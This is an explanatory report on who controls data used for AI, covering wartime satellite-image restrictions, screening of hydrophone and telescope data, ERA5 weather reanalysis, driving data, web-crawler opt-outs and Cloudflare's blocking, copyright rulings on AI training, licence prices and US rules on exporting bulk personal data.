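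Even two weeks hurt journalists' work. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that the main effect was on how certain his team could be while events were still developing. The best-known example of reporting with such images comes from before the restrictions. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied US involvement. News organisations used satellite images and videos to show that an American missile had probably hit the school, and a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion later. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, told Gohd that the ban seemed to affect the American public's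 understanding more than the battlefield. She said it also harmed people who use the images to follow refugees or check crops.

Investigators could still get some images despite the ban. The USGS kept publishing its coarser images, as The Pioneer's *Satellite images reveal Iran war damage* notes, and reporters also bought from Airbus and from suppliers in Asia. The Washington Post checked images published by Iran against older Planet images and Copernicus data. Its reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. They had to use Iranian images to check American claims, and one of them told CJR that recent Planet images would have made the work more precise. Restricting American companies plainly made independent reporting harder, but it is much less clear that it made anything harder for Iran.

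Planet has since lifted part of the ban. By early July it had restored access to about 250,000 images of some 800 places in Iran, according to *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착*, an account of BBC reporting in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. An analyst at Janes, a defence information company, said the damage in the images matched the American and Israeli description of a broad campaign against military infrastructure. Limits remained for most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Israel, Lebanon and Gaza. This pattern fits both the security explanation, since most of the US and allied forces are outside Iran, and the suspicion that Washington would like to hide damage to its own side.

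The remaining limits still appear to be in force. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that commercial companies were restricting images of the Middle East, amid fears in Washington that Iran was using such images to target US sites. The limits may become more formal, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked defence and intelligence officials for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026).

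Foreign governments have an obvious reason to want their own satellites, and Planet already sells them. Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* lists deals with Japan, Germany and Sweden in which Planet builds and launches the satellites, then hands over control. If this continues, a request from Washington to withhold satellite images will cover a smaller share of the world's supply each year.

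### Screening for submarines and spy satellites

Defence agencies also screen scientific data unrelated to a war. Two research networks, the US Ocean Observatories Initiative and Ocean Networks Canada, run cables along the seabed off the Pacific coast of North America. Their hydrophones (underwater microphones) record whales, earthquakes and passing ships. They can also pick up submarines, and the US Navy has a large submarine base nearby, in Washington State. An adversary with a long enough recording could learn what a particular submarine sounds like.

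The navies have agreements with the networks that let them divert the sound, and data from some seismometers, to a secure system before anyone else has access. Reviewers later release what they consider harmless. During a diversion, the Canadian network may publish a filtered version that lacks some frequencies. Ships and submarines make much of their noise at low frequencies, where the largest whales also call. A fin whale calls at about 20 hertz, so a filter that hides a submarine will probably hide the whale too, although dolphins' clicks, which are much higher, will remain.

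Missing hours are a bigger problem if they are not random. Suppose an ecologist uses public recordings to estimate how noisy the sea is for whales. If the navy tends to divert recordings when its vessels are passing, the public recordings will leave out some of the noisiest hours and the estimate will be too low. A machine-learning model that detects whales would have the same gap in its training data. More recordings from the same hydrophone won't fix this, because they will be missing the same kinds of hours.

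The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, mainly a US government project, has a better arrangement. It repeatedly photographs the southern sky with the largest digital camera ever built. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch from each new one and issues an alert for anything that has changed, such as an exploding star. At full operation it should produce up to ten million alerts a night, most within a minute or two. But the camera also photographs American spy satellites, whose orbits are secret.

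An encrypted link carries the images from Chile to a laboratory in California, where an automated system removes alerts caused by satellites. The other alerts go out worldwide almost immediately. Astronomers with data rights receive the full, unredacted images only after 80 hours. By then, a sighting is less useful to an adversary trying to predict where a satellite is, especially if the satellite has changed course.

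Astronomers lose very little this way, because they need the alerts quickly but most other work can wait three days. The automated system could mistake an asteroid passing very close to the Earth for a satellite and hold it back, because the two leave similar streaks, but the delayed image would still show the asteroid. The solution depends on the kind of data, though, because software can cut a satellite's thin line out of a picture, while a submarine's noise overlaps with everything else in the recording.

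### What AI takes from these streams, and the case of ERA5

AI developers use most of these streams. NASA and IBM trained their Prithvi models on Landsat and Copernicus images, and other researchers fine-tune them to map floods or crops. Astronomers use machine learning to sort Rubin's alerts because there are far too many for people to read. Weather forecasting is the clearest example of how a public dataset can change a field, and of what would happen if its holder closed it.

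Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather for every hour since January 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation based in Reading, makes it for the EU's Copernicus programme. ERA5 includes temperature, wind, humidity and many other quantities at points about 31 kilometres apart and at 137 levels from the ground to a height of about 80 kilometres.

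Nobody measured most of these values. In 1950 there was hardly ever an instrument five kilometres above the South Pacific. ECMWF fills the gaps with a conventional weather model, which calculates how the atmosphere moves from the laws of physics. The model makes a short forecast, ECMWF's software corrects it towards the available observations, and the corrected state is the starting point for the next forecast. For a single temperature, the correction amounts to a weighted average:

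x = (b/σ_b² + y/σ_y²) / (1/σ_b² + 1/σ_y²)

where b is the forecast, y the observation, and σ_b and σ_y their typical errors. If the forecast is 14°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 15°C with an error of 0.5°C, the result is 14.8°C, which is nearer to the more reliable source. ERA5 solves an enormous version of this problem, for the whole atmosphere in 12-hour windows, with millions of observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations.

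This gives a machine-learning model a complete record of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on 39 years of ERA5, from 1979 to 2017. The model received two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and learned to predict the next one. To forecast ten days ahead, it takes its own predictions as input and repeats the step 40 times. Each state contains 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points. At four bytes per number, the training set comes to about 54 terabytes, which would take half a day to copy at 10 gigabits per second.

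AI weather models are now in daily use. ECMWF has run its own, AIFS, alongside its conventional forecasts since February 2025. It pretrained AIFS on ERA5 and fine-tuned it on more recent data from its forecasting service. Several technology companies and national weather agencies have also built models on ERA5, without having to collect decades of observations themselves.

ERA5 has had a CC BY licence since July 2025, so anyone may copy, change or use it commercially as long as they credit the source. As with the Protein Data Bank, new terms would not apply to copies already in circulation.

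If ECMWF closed ERA5 tomorrow, existing models would still run, and new developers could still train on copies, including one that Google keeps on its public cloud. NASA and the Japanese and Chinese weather agencies also make their own reconstructions, although AI developers mostly prefer ERA5. The loss would be small at first but would grow as the copies went out of date, since DeepMind found that GraphCast forecast better when its training data included more recent years. Developers would also go without ERA6, the successor to ERA5, if ECMWF closed that too.

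A trained weather model still needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere to make a forecast. ECMWF and the US weather agency both publish these estimates, so if one stopped, forecasters could use the other's, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Both agencies depend on observations that countries share. A 2021 World Meteorological Organization policy commits members to exchange core weather data free of charge, but the organization has no real means of forcing a government to comply. If several large countries stopped sharing, all AI and physics-based forecasts would get worse. A country that wanted to hurt its rivals' forecasts would therefore achieve much more by withholding new observations than by closing an archive, though its own forecasts would suffer if the others retaliated.

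### Driving data

Car makers have never had to share anything comparable to ERA5. Their fleets record how people drive in traffic, and companies use the recordings to train self-driving systems. Tesla said in late 2025 that its customers had driven about 7 billion miles with its most advanced driver-assistance software. If the owner has agreed to share data, the cars send short clips of moments that engineers have asked for, such as hard braking or a driver taking over from the software, rather than everything they record.

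Some companies release samples of their driving data. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers one for non-commercial research, and in 2025 the chip maker Nvidia released about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 50,000 miles. Tesla's fleet would have met a dangerous situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 700 times, but the same situation has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in Nvidia's sample. An academic group can learn ordinary driving from public data, but it will see almost none of the rare events that matter most for safety.

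Waymo's cars have driven a small fraction of the distance Tesla's have, but Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities before Tesla offered a similar service in any. Waymo uses more expensive sensors than Tesla, along with detailed maps and a great deal of simulation. Withholding fleet data therefore makes it harder for newcomers to follow Tesla's approach, but companies that can afford other approaches can still build a self-driving car.

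Nobody outside the companies has copies of the private recordings, so withholding them is more effective than withholding ERA5 would be. Governments also restrict access, for example by limiting exports of maps and vehicle data. A few rules widen access instead. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, people who own or lease a connected car can get the data it generates and pass it to another company. It isn't clear how much raw camera footage this covers, and the recipient may not use the data to build a competing car. Even without these limits, one driver's recordings would be almost useless for training. A rival would have to persuade many thousands of drivers to request their data and share it, and would still get only what the manufacturer had kept.

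## Who decides what AI developers may take from the web?

Tesla can keep its driving recordings private because no customer needs to see them, but a newspaper has to show its articles to strangers to win readers and advertisers. A program can request those articles as easily as a person can. Whether the text is then used to train a model depends on the site's owner, the companies that run the site's infrastructure, the courts and, quite often, whether the developer respects a refusal.

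### From a web page to a training set

A web crawler starts with a list of addresses, requests each page, saves what comes back and adds the links it finds to the list. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Many other developers start from the free archive of Common Crawl, which collects pages with a crawler called CCBot. The archive goes back to 2008 and holds more than 10 petabytes, according to Common Crawl. According to *Common Crawl checker*, a Mozilla audit found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had been trained on this archive in some form.

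Raw web pages are poor training material because they are full of menus, cookie notices and code. The extracted text takes up only about 7% as much space as the raw files, going by the sizes in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Developers then filter the text. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), the makers of C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three widely used filtered datasets, removed duplicates and page boilerplate and kept only some languages. Some filters also involve judgements of taste. C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities.

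Finding duplicates is difficult because copies rarely match exactly. A hundred newspapers may run the same agency story under different headlines, and comparing every pair among two billion pages would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. The makers of FineWeb used a shortcut called MinHash. Their program breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Let s be the number of sequences that two pages share, divided by the number that appear in either. Any one fingerprint then matches with probability s. The program treats the pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in at least one group match, which happens with probability

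P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For pages with 85% of their sequences in common, P is about 99%. For pages with half in common, it is about 5%.

The program keeps one copy of each story, and that copy may not come from the site that paid for the reporting. If a news agency refuses a crawler but a small paper that bought the story doesn't, the program still collects the story from the paper.

### Why robots.txt is only a request

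The traditional way to refuse a crawler is a text file called robots.txt, which a site's owner puts at a fixed address. Two lines are enough to turn OpenAI's training crawler away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash stands for every page on the site. An owner who also wants to refuse Common Crawl adds another pair of lines for its crawler, CCBot, and a further pair for each other crawler they know of and want to block.

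A robots.txt file works only if the crawler fetches it, reads it and obeys it. Otherwise, the server sends the pages as usual. The big search engines have long complied. But in August 2025 the infrastructure company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search firm, was using undeclared identities and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Perplexity disputed this.

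Robots.txt also identifies crawlers by name, not purpose, which is a problem when one crawler has several purposes. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search engine, and Google can use the same pages to train AI. Google therefore offers a second name, Google-Extended, which doesn't belong to a separate crawler. Owners who disallow it are asking Google not to train its Gemini models on their pages. Googlebot still fetches those pages, and owners can't check whether Google complies. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, let owners state purposes directly, with entries such as "ai-train=no", but these too are only preferences. Common Crawl runs an opt-out registry and is helping to develop a shared standard for such preferences, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

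A site that blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in its robots.txt today keeps its pages out of future crawls, but the pages already collected will remain in existing copies.

### How fast refusals have spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement, though its data end in April 2024. It covered the roughly 4,000 web domains that supplied the most text to three training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, plus 10,000 domains chosen at random. It used old snapshots to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the three sets came from sites that completely refused an AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. For the largest domains it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for the news sites among them it reached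 nearly 45%. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023, which gave site owners specific names to block.

These figures overstate what a typical developer would have lost by complying, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it refused at least one of several organisations. Among C4's largest domains, sites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens but Meta's from only 4.1%, because site owners had mostly blocked the company they had heard of. Terms of service, which crawlers mostly don't read, were stricter than robots.txt, and 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling.

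Later studies tend to count sites instead of tokens, which gives lower percentages because most sites are small and don't block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most popular sites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. Only 4.0% blocked Googlebot. About 75% of the news publishers sampled in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, while fewer than 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers.

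The most recent study, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), includes less popular sites. In October 2026, Lawenda visited 3.4 million sites, covering the domains that Common Crawl had recorded in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others. Lawenda also cites *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys robots.txt will therefore collect a lower proportion of good journalism, although these percentages don't measure how much worse the model will be.

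Lawenda also found that most of the Czech refusals came from a single company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. In August and September 2026, Shoptet added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files by default, though customers could change it. Without that default, the Czech refusal rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. On Squarespace, where owners have to turn the refusal on themselves, only 0.19% of sites had done so. Lawenda calls leaving the choice to the host's default "delegated consent". Thousands of Czech shopkeepers are unlikely to have each formed a view on AI training within the same few weeks, and the owners of sites without a refusal are just as unlikely to have all decided to allow it.

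Counting refusals from Common Crawl's own lists gives too low a figure, because sites that block its crawler rarely appear on them. Lawenda checked this with a random sample from the Slovak domain registry and found an opt-out rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on Common Crawl's list.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and more than 20% of web domains. When Cloudflare decides that a request comes from an unwanted crawler, it can return an error message instead of the page. This block doesn't depend on the crawler's operator agreeing to comply, although the operator can still try to disguise the crawler as a human visitor.

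Site owners could already turn on such blocking, but crawlers were allowed in by default. Cloudflare reversed that default in July 2025, CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reports. In practice the change applied to new domains, whose owners Cloudflare asks whether to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare also offered to write customers' robots.txt files for them, and by September more than 3.8 million domains were using this service to refuse training, according to Cloudflare (2025). Lawenda found the Cloudflare-written file on at most 2.1% of the Cloudflare sites in any of the five countries. This probably understates the file's use, because it blocks CCBot and so removes the sites that use it from the lists Lawenda worked from. In the Slovak registry sample, 46 of the 47 sites with the file were missing from Common Crawl's list.

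Cloudflare argues for blocking AI crawlers because they send publishers few visitors in return for the pages they copy. Search engines used to copy pages and send readers back. In mid-2025, Google's crawler took about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI's took 1,700 and Anthropic's took 73,000, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because a crawler that gathers training data would not be expected to send many visitors, but publishers still need revenue to pay their reporters.

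Cloudflare also tried to let publishers charge for crawling. Under Pay Per Crawl, launched as an experiment in 2025, a publisher sets one price for its whole site and decides whether each crawler gets in free, pays or is blocked. According to Cloudflare, a crawler without a payment arrangement receives a notice that it could set one up, instead of the page. By July 2026 the company had replaced this with Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an AI answer. Cloudflare named only two AI partners in the announcement, Ceramic.AI and You.com, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Neither is a big developer, so most sites still have to choose between giving their pages away and withholding them.

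Google was the hardest developer for sites to refuse, because a site that blocks Googlebot risks disappearing from search, and few take that risk. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September Cloudflare would treat crawlers according to all of their purposes, so customers who had blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot unless they chose otherwise. New domains would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

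Cloudflare softened the plan before it took full effect. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented a setting that lets sites refuse AI training and stay in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour these opt-outs, while Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending. Google and Apple already let sites refuse training through robots.txt, so the deal mainly made an existing choice easier to use. Site owners who admit Google's crawler must again trust Google to honour the opt-out.

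Cloudflare has taken some power from AI developers and kept much of it. It decides which crawlers count as honest, what the default setting is for new customers and how payment works, and it has a commercial interest in all three. Network blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so surveys like Lawenda's can't detect them.

### What US courts have decided

Once a crawler has copied material from a site, copyright law determines whether the copying was lawful. In the United States, this usually depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. The first factor most favours the defendant when the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

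Two California judges ruled on language models in June 2025. One of them, Judge Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He also held that it was not fair use to download millions of books from pirate libraries and keep them in a permanent collection. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), he left open whether pirating books purely for training could be fair use.

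In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He wrote that copying books to train AI models without permission would often be illegal and that companies would generally have to pay. A better-prepared plaintiff could well win. The authors are still pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them.

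Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The money covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before fees, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The settlement does not cover works missing from the approved list, anything Anthropic's models write, or anything the company did after August 2025. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books. It had won on training, though people often describe the settlement as a payment for that.

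The first appeals court to rule decided against the developer, but on quite different facts. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. ROSS first asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused (Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). ROSS then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. ROSS could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free, and the court wrote that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in National Law Review, *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*).

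The court expressly distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool only retrieved existing passages. But part of its reasoning could still apply to generative AI cases. It counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, whereas both California judges had refused to count lost training fees. Judge Chhabria objected that the argument is circular: a developer owes a fee only if the use isn't fair, so the missing fee can't be what makes it unfair. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests reconciling the rulings by considering licensing evidence only after a court has found that the use wasn't transformative. If that is right, new licensing deals would help publishers only in cases where the court makes that finding.

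None of these rulings deals with ordinary web pages, but a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which includes suits by news publishers, might. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use, and he had not done so by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT's tool for reading live pages had an implied licence from any site that had not opted out. If the judge agrees, a site's failure to opt out in robots.txt could count as permission, at least for that tool. The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that some training will be fair use and some will not.

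A developer that wins all of these cases will still not have a right to access the pages. Fair use is a defence against a claim of infringement, and it doesn't oblige a publisher to respond to a crawler's requests.

### Europe's opt-out and Britain's undecided law

Under a 2019 European Union law, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also signed a voluntary code that commits them to follow robots.txt. Lawenda points out that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision, a question that matters a great deal for the Czech shops.

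Since August 2025 developers have also had to publish a summary of the content they trained new models on. They have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The official template includes a list of the domains they scraped the most, usually the top 10%. A publisher can learn from the list that a developer crawled its site, but not which articles the developer took, and a small site will probably not be listed.

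Britain has no equivalent rule for commercial developers, because its copyright law allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out like the EU's, but withdrew its support after protests from musicians and writers. A 2025 act required ministers to report on the question but did not change copyright law.

Courts in London and Munich have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights didn't store them. Getty later won permission to appeal. It had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court found that OpenAI's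 models did contain copies of German song lyrics, since they could reproduce them almost word for word. A developer can avoid British rules on training by training elsewhere, but it is much harder to avoid a rule that treats the weights themselves as a copy.

### What licences cost

Some developers pay for text despite the uncertainty. A licence protects them from lawsuits and gives them access to paywalled material and a steady supply of new articles. Few prices are public, and those below come mostly from press reports.

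| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit | Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half of it to the author |
| The New York Times | Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

It is hard to tell from these deals what training alone is worth, because some also let the buyer show articles in its answers, and Reddit's gives Google quick access to new posts. The HarperCollins deal gives the clearest price, because it is priced per book and is specifically for training. Anthropic paid less per book in its settlement, but got no right to future use.

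Very few websites could get deals like these, because buyers negotiate with owners of large, distinctive collections and won't negotiate with each of the 40 million hosts in a monthly crawl. Even at one cent a page, the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl would cost $21.6 million, an amount Google could pay every month but a university could not.

Another problem for platforms is that they don't own the content they sell. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit can't easily sue a crawler for copyright infringement. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, it relied on other claims, including breach of its user agreement. That October it sued Perplexity and three companies that collect data, accusing them of getting around technical barriers by taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's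 search engine could reach, and that its text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

A platform's terms of service may not give it the right to stop companies from scraping its users' posts. In 2024, a federal judge rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to use its terms against the scraping company Bright Data. He reasoned that X was trying to give itself something like copyright in posts that belonged to its users.

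### Publishers, developers and the archives caught between them

Publishers argue that they pay for work that developers copy for free and then use to answer questions that once brought readers to the publishers' sites. An opt-out puts the burden on publishers, who have to know every crawler's name and can't withdraw old copies or stop others from reposting their articles. They would prefer developers to ask first. Roger Lynch, who runs the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said in a statement released by Cloudflare that innovation can rest on permission and partnership "when AI companies can no longer take anything they want for free."

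Developers reply that a model learns patterns from text, that copyright has never protected facts or style, and that nobody could get permission from the owners of billions of pages. The last argument is their strongest, because most of those owners have never said yes or no, and many would be impossible to find. But it is much less persuasive for newspapers and other large publishers that are easy to find and have clearly refused.

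Researchers have a stronger case for access than commercial developers, but the technical tools for restricting crawlers mostly don't reflect it. EU law lets universities and libraries mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out. In robots.txt, site owners can treat commercial and academic crawlers differently only by naming them separately, and many publishers block both. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is hard to classify because it serves both groups. More than 12,000 research papers have cited Common Crawl's data, and AI companies train on it.

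The Internet Archive has suffered most visibly. Its Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, which historians and reporters use when the originals change or vanish. In January 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of its crawlers. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* reports that The New York Times said it blocked the archive because the Wayback Machine gave AI companies and others "unfettered access to Times content" without authorisation.

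There is little evidence that AI companies are taking publishers' articles through the Internet Archive. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this happened to its articles. But a 2023 Washington Post analysis found pages from the archive in the C4 dataset, so SAN's statement that there is no evidence of anyone training on the archive's copies is too strong. The archive says it now limits bulk downloading. Publishers that block it are closing a route that developers have used at least a little, but they are also leaving a gap in the public record that nobody will be able to fill later. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) notes that many of these publishers still let commercial databases such as ProQuest and LexisNexis index their articles. Researchers at well-funded universities will therefore lose less than a local reporter or an amateur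 historian.

Library groups and the Internet Archive sided with the AI developer in the ROSS case, in a brief listed in the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). Like the developer, a legal start-up, they depend on copying material without asking permission. Longpre and colleagues also relied on such copying when they reconstructed eight years of robots.txt files from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If enough sites block the archive, nobody will be able to repeat that study.

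## How do governments stop data from crossing borders?

Websites that refuse AI crawlers rarely care which country a crawler comes from, but the country matters a great deal to governments. Several now require permission to send genomes, maps and location records abroad, somewhat as they do for advanced chips. Because customs officers can't stop a file transfer, governments forbid people under their jurisdiction to hand the data over, and threaten them with fines or prison if they do.

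The broadest American rule restricting cross-border data transfers is the Data Security Program (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect on 8 April 2025. On its *Data Security* page, the Department of Justice calls the program's restrictions "effectively export controls".

### Who and what the US rule covers

The rule limits when Americans can give bulk personal data about other Americans to six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also limits transfers to "covered persons", whom those governments could pressure. The Department of Justice defines this group to include companies based in a country of concern or at least half owned from one, foreigners who work for such companies or governments, and foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern.

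Residence and employer matter more than nationality. A Chinese citizen doing a doctorate in Boston counts as a US person and can work with the data. A German who works in Munich for a company headquartered in Shanghai is a covered person. The Attorney General can also designate specific people or companies as covered persons, wherever they are.

The rule applies only above certain thresholds, which are lowest for 'omic data, meaning large-scale measurements of a person's genes, gene activity or proteins.

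| Data about Americans | Threshold | Hiring, outsourcing or investment that gives a covered person access |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes, whole or partial | More than 100 people | Prohibited |
| Other human 'omic data | More than 1,000 people | Prohibited |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices | Allowed with security measures |
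| Personal health data | More than 10,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Personal financial data | More than 10,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 people | Allowed with security measures |

The count includes everything that passes between the same two parties over twelve months, so splitting a dataset into small batches doesn't avoid the threshold. Removing names doesn't avoid it either, because de-identified and encrypted records also count. Two kinds of data are restricted in any amount because they could expose government staff: precise locations in listed sensitive areas, and personal data that a seller advertises as being about current or recent government employees, including soldiers.

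The rule covers data above a threshold only when it changes hands through a sale, a licence or a similar commercial deal, or through an agreement with a supplier, employee or investor. It prohibits sales and licences to covered persons for every type of data in the table. Agreements with suppliers, employees and investors are mostly "restricted", which means an American company may go ahead if it masks or encrypts the data to meet federal security requirements, hires an independent auditor every year and keeps records for ten years.

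Under the rule, no security measure makes it legal to give people in a country of concern access to 'omic data. In one of the rule's examples, a US cloud company stores genomes for a research clinic and employs technicians in a country of concern. The arrangement is illegal even though the technicians can access the files only in encrypted form.

The exemptions are broad. The Department of Justice's *FACT SHEET* lists exemptions for ordinary banking, telecommunications, and routine business, such as payroll, between an American company and its foreign subsidiary. Drug companies can send de-identified patient data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a medicine, and most clinical trials overseen by the US drug regulator are also exempt. An online shop can send a customer's address to a merchant in China to fulfil an order, but National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor*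 notes that this exemption doesn't cover reusing the address for marketing. The department can also license individual transactions.

### A US laboratory and a Chinese university

A US laboratory funded entirely by a private foundation might have the genomes of 150 Americans and gene-activity profiles from 800 others. It wants to share both datasets with a university in China that is a covered person.

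The genomes exceed their threshold of 100, but the profiles don't exceed theirs of 1,000, so the laboratory could share the profiles without the genomes. It could also add profiles from another 200 people within the same twelve months.

Sending the two sets together is riskier. The Justice Department's fact sheet applies the lowest threshold in a mixed dataset to the whole dataset, which would put the 800 profiles well over the limit. The regulation is less clear, because its paragraph on mixed data is about combining different categories, and genomes and other 'omic data are in the same category. Adding names or birth dates to the file would bring it more clearly under that paragraph.

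Even the gene-activity profiles alone could count as genomic data. Scientists usually measure gene activity by sequencing RNA, and the raw readings reveal some of a person's genetic variants. The rule defines genomic data to include any subset of a person's genetic instructions, so a cautious lawyer might count 800 raw profiles as 800 partial genomes. A table of activity levels without the raw readings would be safer.

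The laboratory can send all 150 genomes if the two teams are writing a paper together and neither pays the other. The rule includes a nearly identical example, which the Department of Justice concludes isn't data brokerage. But the same transfer is illegal if the Chinese university gives the laboratory a grant that requires it to hand over the genomes. The laboratory also can't pay the university to analyse the genomes, or to sequence blood samples from the same 150 people, because the university would then be a supplier with access to bulk 'omic data.

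Making a security rule depend on payment is odd, since a foreign intelligence agency learns as much from a free genome as from one it has bought. The distinction makes more sense as a way to leave ordinary scientific collaboration alone, but it also exempts a common way scientists share genomes from the strictest part of the rule.

### When an AI model counts as data

The rule's examples treat an AI model as data when someone can extract the training data from it, but the rule doesn't ban exports of AI models in general.

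In one example, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. The chatbot can reproduce some of those records when prompted in the right way, and the subsidiary knows or should know this. It sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The parent's subscription therefore counts as licensing the health data, which is prohibited.

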